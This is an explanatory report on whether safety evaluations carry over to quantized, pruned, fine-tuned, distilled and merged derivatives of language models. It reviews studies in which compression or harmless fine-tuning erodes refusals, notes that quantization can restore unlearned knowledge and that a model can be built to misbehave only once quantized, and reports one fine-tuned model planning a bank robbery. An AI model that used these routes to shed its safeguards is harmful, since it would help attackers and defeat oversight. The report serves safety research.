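# Should safety evaluations carry over to compressed and repackaged derivatives of AI models?

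## What is a derivative of an AI model, and what does it mean for a safety evaluation to carry over?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Even a model small enough for a laptop has several billion weights. During training, a program adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous amount of text, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The model also has a configuration file that describes how the weights fit together, a tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces the model works on, and software that does the arithmetic, all of which are small compared with the weights.

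Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, very often through the company Hugging Face, whose website is the largest public collection of models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists what a repository there can hold: the model files, the configuration and tokenizer, a licence, evaluation results and a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training data and limits. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them and upload the result.

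Before a release, the developer or an outside body usually runs safety evaluations, which test what harm the model could enable, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. These evaluations are run on one artifact, meaning an exact set of model files with particular software and settings. Most users will end up with a different artifact. The tested model is the parent, and any model or package made from it is a derivative. Letting a safety evaluation carry over means counting the parent's result as evidence about the derivative without repeating the full test. How strong that evidence is depends on how the derivative was made and on what the test was meant to establish.

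### The kinds of derivative

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, and a laptop can run it.

In a simple version of the procedure, the software works through the weights in blocks. Suppose the weights in one block lie between -0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the software spaces 16 levels evenly across that range, 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.43 is rounded to 0.4. The file stores it as the number 12, because 0.4 is twelve steps above the bottom value, and stores the bottom value and step size once for the whole block. The rounding error for this weight is 0.03, and no error in the block can exceed 0.05. With 2 bits there would be only four levels, 0.5 apart, and the same weight would be rounded to 0.2. Nearly every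 calculation in the network now gives a slightly different result, even though the model has had no further training.

Rounding errors matter more in weights that multiply large signals. Calibration data is a sample of text that the software runs through the model to find these weights. GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, rounds the weights in sequence and uses the calibration data to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) rescales the weights that calibration shows to matter most, so that rounding affects them less. GGUF is a file format that stores a whole model in a single file for llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. People make quantized GGUF files both with and without calibration.

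That last choice can decide whether the model works at all. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran programming tasks on 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of the files, all low-bit versions of small models, were useless. Six solved none of the 164 problems, and the seventh solved six. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same scores, so those files had not been corrupted. With the same weights and software, adding a calibration step raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score from zero to between 76 and 113 at three levels of quantization. So "the 3-bit version" of a model can mean a file that works or one that doesn't, and a test result reported for it may come from a different file than the one a user has. None of the registries that Patodiya examined documented a functional test of their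 files.

Pruning also saves memory and time by removing weights or whole layers that seem to contribute little. Developers often judge their contribution on a sample of text too, so a part of the network that the sample never exercises can look expendable.

A derivative made by distillation need not contain any of its parent's weights. A developer has a large model answer many prompts and trains a smaller one to imitate the answers, hoping to get most of the ability at a fraction of the running cost. Because this requires only the large model's outputs, it works even when that model's weights are secret. The smaller model is often an existing one, in which case it gets its weights from one parent and much of its behaviour from another.

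Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, such as medical notes or text in a language that the parent handles badly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A variant that needs less computing power leaves the parent's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which its maker can publish as a separate file.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, with no further training. The simplest method averages them, so a weight of 0.40 in one model and 0.46 in the other becomes 0.43. People use merging to combine, for example, one model's skill in mathematics with another's in Japanese, with very little computation. According to *Model Merging* (2026), it works only if all the models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Each of these models may have its own safety results, but none of those results come from testing the merged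 model.

Repackaging changes what surrounds a model's weights without changing the weights themselves. It can change the prompt template (the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends), the filters that screen inputs and outputs, the settings that control randomness, or the serving software. Companies repackage models to fit them into a product or to make them run faster.

Real derivatives often combine several of these, and a single term such as "fine-tuning" can refer to quite different operations. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques by what changes, why, what data the change needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it touches, and what type of model it applies to. A typical adapter changes the parameters for specialization or efficiency,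 using a small labelled dataset. The change is lasting, confined to a swappable part of the model, and suited to neural networks but not to older kinds of machine learning. Duration is a useful dimension here because an instruction that lasts for one conversation and a retrained weight can both alter behaviour, but only the weight appears in the model file.

The scheme leaves out output filters and other controls around the model. Afdideh and colleagues say they are limiting the scheme's scope, not suggesting that regulators can ignore these controls. The scheme also records what someone did to a model but doesn't measure how much its behaviour changed, so two adapters with the same six entries could have completely different effects on refusals. Afdideh and colleagues treat whether a change requires fresh certification as a separate question.

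### What the test was supposed to establish

"The model passed its safety tests" can mean several things, and they don't travel equally well.

A safety finding can mean that the model lacks a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network, even when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it. Compression mostly removes ability, so it seems reasonable to expect a finding of "not capable" to hold for a quantized or pruned copy. That expectation is much less reasonable for a fine-tuned copy, because its maker may have trained it on exactly the material the parent lacked. If the parent was capable, a compressed copy might have lost the ability, but that is not a safe assumption.

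A safety evaluation can also describe a model's tendencies, meaning how it behaves when nobody is trying to elicit a particular behavior. Such an evaluation measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, misleads a user, or cheats on a task over some set of prompts. Any of the changes above could raise or lower these frequencies. There is no general reason to think that rounding the weights makes a model less honest, or to rule it out.

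The tests may instead have measured the strength of the safeguards, meaning how much effort it takes to get past the refusals and filters. That strength depends on the worst case, which averages measure poorly. Suppose a parent model declines 990 of 1,000 harmful requests and its quantized copy also declines 990. The parent's overall tendency to refuse has carried over, but the ten requests that get through may be a different ten, and those are the ones an attacker is looking for. Some safeguards are also separate from the weights. If the developer tested a chatbot with an output filter, the result does not apply to someone who runs the weights without that filter, even if the copy is exact.

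The worrying case is a derivative that keeps a dangerous capability but loses the safeguard. An overall safety score could easily hide this because it combines the capability and safeguard results.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing which model comes from which. The number that derive from another model is less certain, because the public records depend heavily on what uploaders declare. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined the metadata of the 2,556,240 models present on 3 February 2026 and found a usable link to a parent for 750,495, or about 29%. After removing faulty links, they counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merged models, with some overlap between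 the groups. These figures don't count distilled models separately, because the hub's "finetune" label also covers them (*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, 2026), and they have no category for pruned or repackaged models.

The real number of quantizations is probably much higher. Delangue (2026), the head of Hugging Face, put the number of GGUF models alone at 176,000 in May. Growth of roughly five to ten thousand a month since February explains only about half of the difference.

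In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined download records for a sample of the most popular models, which covers about half of all downloads. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of these downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. They also describe a new layer of intermediaries who convert other people's models into more convenient formats, often by quantizing them. Three such organisations accounted for over 22% of downloads of models from the most recent year.

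The developer who ran the safety tests therefore plays little part in producing most of the files in circulation. The clearest case is Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the figure at 151,448 by the summer, with 180 to 210 new repositories a day. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest of Hugging Face's mid-year figures, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54. If that is right, the original developer made about one in 500 of these conversions.

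A model can also have many generations of derivatives. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg trace the descendants of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model. It had eighteen direct derivatives, of which thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but their descendants brought the family to 147 models over five generations. Laufer and colleagues found lineages of nearly 40 generations elsewhere on the hub. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), 99.41% of quantized models have no derivatives.

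Quantized and fine-tuned models therefore pose different problems. A quantized model is usually one short step from its parent and goes straight to users, so if its maker skips a test, no later developer will catch the omission. With fine-tuned models, the result may have to carry over several times in a row, and small differences can add up. If each of five generations lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point, which might look harmless each time, the last model's rate is five points below that of the model that was tested.

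### Four possible answers

One answer is to test every artifact. Ferrara (2026) asks for something close to this for quantized builds in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*. This approach relies least on inferring one artifact's safety from tests of another, but with around two hundred new derivatives of a single model family every day, it is hard to see who would run the tests.

By contrast, the European Commission leans towards letting results stand unless the change is large, and its guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the parent model. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg object that some techniques change behaviour substantially while using almost no computing power.

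A middle position is that a derivative may inherit the parent's results once someone has shown the two to be equivalent. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, argues that anyone claiming equivalence should declare a margin in advance and use a statistical test to show that the difference is smaller than that margin. Singh is writing about accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, not safety, but drug regulators have long treated copies of medicines in roughly this way.

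The remaining answer is for the developer to test in advance what others could turn the parent model into, by fine-tuning it for harmful uses before anyone else can. In 2025, OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models for misuse in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous they would become.

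## Does safe behaviour survive quantization and pruning?

A model quantized to 5 bits or more usually refuses harmful requests about as often as its parent. At 4 bits, some files behave like the parent, some refuse far less, and a few refuse more. Below 3 bits, damage is common. Users cannot reliably tell which kind of 4-bit file they have from its format, size or score on ordinary tasks. There is much less evidence on pruning.

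### Refusals can fall while quality holds

Teams that quantize a model often check first whether it still performs well, and may cut back on safety testing if it does. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that shortcut is sound.

Kadadekar tested six models from four families, the largest in the 7-billion-parameter class. Each model came in up to seven GGUF precision levels, and most also came in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. That gave 51 builds (combinations of model and format), including one baseline per model. Each build answered several hundred ordinary prompts, such as requests to summarize a text or write code, and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts included plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and questions that test for truthfulness and bias. An AI model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the safety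 answers.

In nine builds, quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. Its refusal rate fell by 68.2 points, while its BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning, rose by 8.5. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the original judge on about 90% of them. All nine builds still showed the same pattern under the second judge's labels.

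The formats differed sharply:

| Format | Builds | Quality held but refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, as judged by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

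Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds kept their quality but refused less often. Two others, both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both refusals and quality, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The GGUF files with 4 or more bits did much better, although Kadadekar still rejected one 4-bit file after the full set of safety checks.

A quality score misses this because quality tests use ordinary tasks and compare the model's output with a good answer. A model that has stopped refusing can still summarize a news story as well as before, and the tests include nothing it should refuse.

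A quality score could still be useful if it rose and fell with safety. Kadadekar tested this by tracking every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure, 36 in all, across each model's precision levels. Every pair moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. For BERTScore and refusals, the split was three models to three. A rule such as "approve the file if quality holds", tuned on one model family, could therefore approve the less safe files in another. Each correlation rests on only a few precision levels, and Kadadekar puts more weight on the nine failed builds.

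### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

In an August 2026 article, Ferrara called for re-testing quantized builds because of a different failure, stereotyping. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions. But when they answered open-ended questions in eight languages, an AI judge found stereotypes in 24 to 27% of the answers. These were everyday questions, such as one from a landlord whose late-paying tenants include both students and middle-aged people.

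Those figures cover only compressed builds, so they cannot show that compression caused the stereotyping. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), the paper behind the article, did not at first include this test at full precision, but its December revision does. In a three-turn version of the test, Qwen3.6-27B endorsed the stereotype in 30.9% of its first answers at full precision, 30.5% at 4 bits and 32.2% at about 2.8 bits. A 1-bit model trained from it reached 33.0%. So nearly all of the stereotyping was present before compression, and an evaluator who put the same open-ended questions to the parent model would have found it.

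Whether compression makes it worse also depends on the judge. In the first version of the paper, with Qwen3-8B (from the same family as the tested model) as the judge, the rate almost doubled, from 4.2% at about 5 bits per weight to 7.8% at one. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, it rose only slightly, from 23.8% to 26.6%. Ferrara left the question open.

The revised paper has a clearer result on rebuttals, meaning answers that challenge the stereotype, correct it or decline to go along with it. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the rebuttal rate stayed within 5 points of its full-precision level. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every build. Instead of rebutting, the most heavily quantized Qwen files mostly stopped writing and repeated the prompt, so they were broken more than biased. Gemma-4-31B at 2.2 bits and the 1-bit model kept writing, and when they had to continue an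 article, they endorsed the stereotype 17 and 20 points more often, respectively. On the eight-language test, the 1-bit model did what the loaded question asked more often, but it did not endorse the stereotype more often.

In these tests, compression did substantial damage below 3 bits but little at 4. Scores on the standard refusal and multiple-choice checks moved by only 3 to 8 points, and those checks don't measure rebuttals. The 1-bit result is weaker evidence about rounding than the others, because that model's makers trained it instead of simply rounding the weights of Qwen3.6-27B.

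### Why the studies disagree

At moderate compression, Kadadekar's and Ferrara's results barely conflict, even though Kadadekar found that refusals collapsed and Ferrara found that they held. The collapses were in AWQ and GPTQ builds. The quantized files that Ferrara lists for Qwen and Gemma are GGUF builds, and Kadadekar also found small changes in that format at 4 bits and above. Ferrara's "4-bit" Qwen file averages 5.2 bits per weight because it stores some parts of the network at more than 4 bits.

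The results conflict more at 2 to 3 bits, where judged refusals moved by up to 16 points in Kadadekar's tests, about twice the largest shift in Ferrara's. Model size could plausibly explain this, since Ferrara's two main models have 27 and 31 billion parameters. But those models are also newer and answered different prompts, and nobody has varied size alone.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AWQ and GPTQ are simply the dangerous formats. Prasad and Pal tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Six AI judges scored about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations.

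With 4-bit AWQ quantization, attacks succeeded no more often than before on seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature destabilized individual decisions more than quantization did. In vulnerable models, a measure of how often the decision flipped reached 53% at the highest temperature, even where the average success rate had changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically amplify each other's effects.

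AWQ left most models in one set unchanged but removed refusals from most models in another. An earlier audit by Kharinaev and colleagues covered 66 quantized variants and found that no method was consistently the safest.

#### How much of the change is in the measurement?

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) splits a measured change into the true change and the change in the counting method's error. If the method is equally inaccurate for the original model and the quantized copy, it can make a real effect look smaller, but it can't create or reverse one. It can create a false effect or reverse a real one if its error changes with the model's numerical precision.

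Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests both before and after quantization, but words its refusals differently afterwards. If a keyword list matches 86 of the refusals before quantization and 70 after, the measured refusal rate drops by 16 points even though the model refuses as often as before.

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A typical keyword list caught only a third of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample, partly because one family of models wrote refusals with a curly apostrophe that the list did not contain. The sample deliberately included known failures of this kind, but the list caught only 60% of the refusals in the rest of the sample. With a corrected list, the refusal rate across the eight models fell by 4.7 percentage points when they were quantized to 4 bits. After adjusting the results to match human labels, they estimated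 that harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. The two figures differ partly because a small model can fail to refuse without giving any harmful help. The adjustment is rough, since it is based on 100 responses labelled by two people who often disagreed.

This is relevant to Kadadekar's results too. The builds that lost refusals also worded the remaining ones in more varied ways, which makes pattern matching less reliable. For one 4-bit build of Mistral 7B, the refusal rates from pattern matching and the AI judge differ by 65 points. The 3-bit build on Kadadekar's list of nine lost 13.6 points on the measure used for that list, but no 3-bit build changed by more than 8.2 points when scored by the AI judge. Pattern-matching errors may account for some of the smaller drops, but they don't explain the large drops in the AWQ and GPTQ builds, where the AI judge also found changes of more than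 50 points.

#### Each build has its own rounding error

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gives the most direct explanation of why even careful audits can disagree. Kaya tested three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, in two ways. In one test, the software wrote the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model continued it. In the other, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the whole reply itself.

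Two of the three models changed at 4 bits, in opposite directions. Once the software had started a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for its parent, according to an AI judge. By Kaya's own labels, the rise was larger, at 19 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but this is not clearly an improvement, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

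Each model may shift in a particular direction whenever its weights are disturbed, or the shifts may depend on the specific errors that rounding made. To find out, Kaya made versions of the models with errors of the same size in different patterns. Some had the real rounding errors shuffled within each block of weights, and some had random noise. Another had each rounding error reversed, so if rounding takes a weight from 0.43 down to 0.40, this version moves it up to 0.46.

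On average, the six shuffled and random versions hardly changed either model's behaviour. The mirror versions shifted both models in the opposite direction from the real rounding, although neither shift was significant on its own. Kaya also scaled the real errors, and the behaviour changed roughly in proportion. With half the rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B complied 5.8 points less often, though it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The direction of the shifts came mostly from the specific errors, but shuffled errors alone reproduced about half of Llama's shift, so some of it may be a general tendency that doesn't depend on the specific errors.

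Two 4-bit files of the same model can therefore behave differently, as Kaya found. An AWQ build reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. A common 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model. The number of bits doesn't explain the Q4_K_M result for Qwen2.5-3B, because another build with the same 5.0 bits per weight did shift. An audit of "4-bit Qwen" covers only the build it tested, since other 4-bit builds have different rounding errors.

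### What might go wrong inside the model

Ferrara proposes that whether safe behaviour survives depends on the margin, which is the gap between a model's internal scores for refusing and complying. Rounding the weights shifts this gap a little. If the shifts are random with typical size σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Storing one bit fewer per weight doubles the spacing between the values a weight can take, and so doubles σ.

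A decision with a margin of 2 flips about 0.003% of the time when σ is 0.5. Removing one bit doubles σ to 1, and the decision then flips 2.3% of the time. For a decision with a margin of 0.5, the same change raises the rate from 16% to 31%. Ferrara argues that safety training directly reinforces the refusal of openly harmful requests, so those decisions have wide margins. Developers seldom train a model specifically not to volunteer a stereotype, so that decision has a narrow margin and flips first.

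The margin account fits several results. In Prasad and Pal's study, 4-bit AWQ did the most damage to the model that was least safe at the start. Kaya cites a separate experiment by Razan and Shivam in which quantization broke the refusals that the full-precision model had held most weakly. But that experiment also found more flips than purely random noise would predict, and Kaya's controls show that the actual quantization errors push many decisions in the same direction. The margin account also doesn't easily explain Kadadekar's collapses, in which small models stopped refusing quite direct requests, unless small models have narrow margins on those requests too.

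A second explanation is the calibration data that methods such as GPTQ rely on. If that data is ordinary chat and code with almost no harmful requests, little in it would lead the method to protect the weights behind refusals. The compressed model's average output stays close to the parent's, but its rare, safety-relevant output may not.

*Q-resafe* (2025), a study of quantization and safety that also proposes a repair, supports this. Safety declined even with harmless calibration data, and it could drop dramatically when the data contained harmful examples. Lower bit widths made the decline worse. Kadadekar's table is also consistent with this, since AWQ and GPTQ both rely on calibration. But Kaya first found the two shifts in builds that used plain rounding with no calibration data, and the calibrated AWQ build did not change Llama-3.2-3B's behaviour. Poor calibration data can probably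 do harm, but quantizing without calibration data does not prevent these shifts.

Many newer methods also rotate or rescale the weights before rounding them, to reduce the rounding error. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists their effect on safety as a research gap. It also warns that safety results from a full-precision model do not automatically transfer to a low-bit version.

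#### Looking inside does not replace testing

If quantization damaged one identifiable part of the network, an evaluator could inspect that part instead of testing the model's behaviour. The obvious candidate is the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that largely controls whether it refuses. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) attributes the loss of refusals in models quantized to 4 bits to the suppression of this kind of safety signal.

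The measurements don't support that very well. Kadadekar compared the refusal direction in quantized builds with the original and found a similarity above 0.97 in every build (1 means identical), including those whose refusals had collapsed. Neither the model's uncertainty about its first word nor its general confidence distinguished the dangerous builds from the others. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts did have 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true across the AWQ and GPTQ builds generally, whether or not refusals had fallen.

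Kaya measured how strongly the model's activity pointed along the refusal direction, not whether the direction itself had changed. In Qwen2.5-3B, activity along this direction weakened at 4 bits, as expected, but it weakened nearly as much in several builds that had not become more compliant. In Llama-3.2-3B, the version with doubled rounding errors refused the most, even though its activity had moved away from the refusal direction.

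Kadadekar had more success with the wording of the refusals. A score based on the refusals' length and the variety of their openings flagged all nine failed builds, plus a borderline one, and put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. Kadadekar set the weights and cut-offs using those same 45 builds, so the score may do worse on new ones. Kadadekar recommends using it to decide which files must have a safety test, but does not treat a low score as proof that a file is safe.

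### Larger models and other kinds of compression

Most of these experiments used small models. Kadadekar's had at most about 7 billion parameters, Kaya's had 3 to 4 billion, and Abbas and colleagues' had fewer than 2 billion. Ferrara's Gemma-4-31B has just over 30 billion. People quantize much larger models than these, and the results may well be better for those models, but that is a guess.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they compressed the key-value cache rather than the weights. The serving software uses this cache to store intermediate results for the text so far, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. Storing the cache with fewer bits saves memory and leaves the model file unchanged.

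Across eleven models and 1,894 prompts, low-bit caches could remove refusals with little other visible change. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied by up to four bits between model families. Even at 8 bits, one common format flipped 30.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's decisions, roughly 150 times as many as in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit levels. So the good record of 8-bit weights doesn't extend to every 8-bit component.

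Other shortcuts approximate the values a network computes as it runs. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* covers seven such techniques, including rounding these values and setting some to zero. Safety declined consistently across ten models.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* reports results for Qwen-2.5-7B after pruning the weights closest to zero. The model answered 2% of the harmful requests that its parent had refused when 10% of the weights were removed, and 7% when 20% were removed. The paper attributes this to the weights behind safe behaviour tending to be small, so this kind of pruning removes them early.

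That is possible, but two points from one model are weak evidence for it. The measure also counts the refusals that pruning removed but not any it added. In Kaya's tests, even 8-bit builds changed the label on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out, so the overall rate did not change significantly. The 2% figure could reflect only this kind of label change, though the rise to 7% is harder to dismiss. Neither figure is much evidence about pruning that removes whole layers, or about a model that its developer has retrained after pruning.

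### Knowledge that rounding can bring back

A finding of "not capable" may not hold for a compressed copy if the original model lacks the capability only because its developer trained it to forget something (known as unlearning). Developers try to change the weights as little as possible during unlearning to avoid damaging the model's other knowledge.

Quantization can bring back knowledge that unlearning removed if enough weights round to the values they would have had without the unlearning. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.41. At 4 bits, with levels 0.1 apart, both values round to 0.4, so the change is lost. At 8 bits, the same range has 256 levels about 0.006 apart, and the two values stay distinct. A developer who relies on unlearning to claim that a model lacks a capability therefore needs to test a 4-bit version too, even if the full-precision model passes.

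According to earlier work that Kaya cites, a model can also be built to behave well at full precision and misbehave only once quantized.

### Repairs

Alignment-aware quantization tries to prevent the damage by choosing a rounding that preserves safe behaviour as well as ordinary answers. A rounding that weakens refusals is penalised even if ordinary answers stay the same. Kadadekar discusses these methods but does not test them, and argues that anyone who uses one should test safety directly, since a quality score would not reliably show whether the method had worked.

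Other repairs are made after quantization. *Q-resafe* uses the original model to help create a set of safety examples, then adjusts only the weights that matter most for safety, to try to preserve the model's other abilities. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes moving the quantized weights back towards the part of the weight space associated with safe behaviour. For caches, Xu and colleagues use 20 prompts to diagnose how a particular model fails, then give more bits to the layers that need them, so the fix differs from model to model. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. At best, it recovered 97% of the lost safety behaviour, and it used at most 7% more memory.

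Simpler remedies have had mixed results. In the first version of Ferrara's paper, letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen but barely changed it in Gemma. Those rates came from the Qwen judge, whose labels did not agree with the independent judges' labels. Kaya tried smaller rounding blocks and a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit weights, but neither removed the shift in Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya recommends using 8-bit weights where memory allows, and otherwise comparing each 4-bit build with its original.

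A repaired build also needs that comparison, because the repair changes the weights again or changes the precision of the cache, and the parent's safety tests covered neither change.

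## Does safe behaviour survive distillation, fine-tuning and merging?

Training a chat model further on harmless data often weakens its refusals, in extreme cases by more than 80 percentage points, but sometimes it changes little or even makes the model safer. There is much less evidence on merging. Distilled models tend to refuse less than the models whose weights they started from, unless their makers also try to pass on refusals.

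### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists several later studies that found the same in other models.

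Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on up to five harmless datasets. Most runs used adapters and only 1,600 examples. They did every run three times with different random seeds, and also fine-tuned two of the models in full. They then gave each of the 138 derivatives 288 harmful requests and used an AI judge to count how often it complied.

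| Training data | Method | Derivatives | Compliance up by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca) | Adapter | 72 | 63 |
| General instructions | Full fine-tuning | 18 | 18 |
| One task (school maths or medical exam questions) | Adapter | 48 | 3 |

Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before training. With adapters trained on general instructions, it complied with 34 to 59%, and after full fine-tuning, with 54 to 84%. One version trained on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, began planning a bank robbery when asked for help with one. After the same amount of training on maths problems, the model still refused. This is plausibly because harmful requests look much like Alpaca instructions, which all come with helpful answers, but don't look like maths problems.

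The type of data alone was enough to predict the outcome for 108 of the 120 adapters. The 12 misses included all three task-data failures, which came from one model, OLMo-2-13B. Its harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on school maths. Results also varied with the seed. Runs with the same parent, data and settings differed by up to 26 points, and in 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, only some seeds crossed the 10-point line. Fraser and colleagues saw similar variation in a small Llama model trained on Dolly, which fulfilled 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending on the seed.

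### What else predicts the loss

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found that training on task data did more harm to safety than Cao and colleagues reported. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven narrow tasks. Mistral-7B, which gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts in one benchmark even before training, became substantially less safe under cautious settings. The other two models started at about 10 to 13%. A tenfold higher learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) increased the damage in all three models on most tasks. It usually improved task accuracy too, so a developer who picks the settings with the best task score may well get a less safe model.

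The learning rate can't fully explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues used the higher of Zhang's two rates for their adapters, and training on task data still did little damage. Their full fine-tuning used the lower rate and did the most damage. But Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably make a model less safe, and that poor training choices are often the cause when it does.

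When fine-tuning makes a model less safe, the new content seems to matter more than the act of training. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then trained it on its own answers. It was much less harmful than versions trained on the datasets' own answers, though by the end of training it was slightly more harmful than the original model.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also starts from the model's own answers. The model attempts a maths or coding problem many times, and training makes the attempts that pass an automatic check more likely. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with the models they started from and found that the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. In two models trained by imitating worked solutions, it rose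 by 24.75 points.

They also give a mathematical reason. In the ideal case, training changes the probability p(r) of each way of answering, r, to

p*(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(g(r)/β),

where g(r) is the chance that the answer passes the check and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its parent. A maths checker gives zero to a refusal and zero to a harmful answer. Both probabilities are multiplied by the same number, so the balance between them stays where it was. It shifts only if passing the check and being safe are correlated.

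However, the theory treats each prompt separately, while real training changes weights that all prompts share. The average improvement also came partly from a maths model that had given harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest benchmark. On the same benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter chat model's share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning, though this was still far below the 27.5% and 50.3% of the two models trained by imitation.

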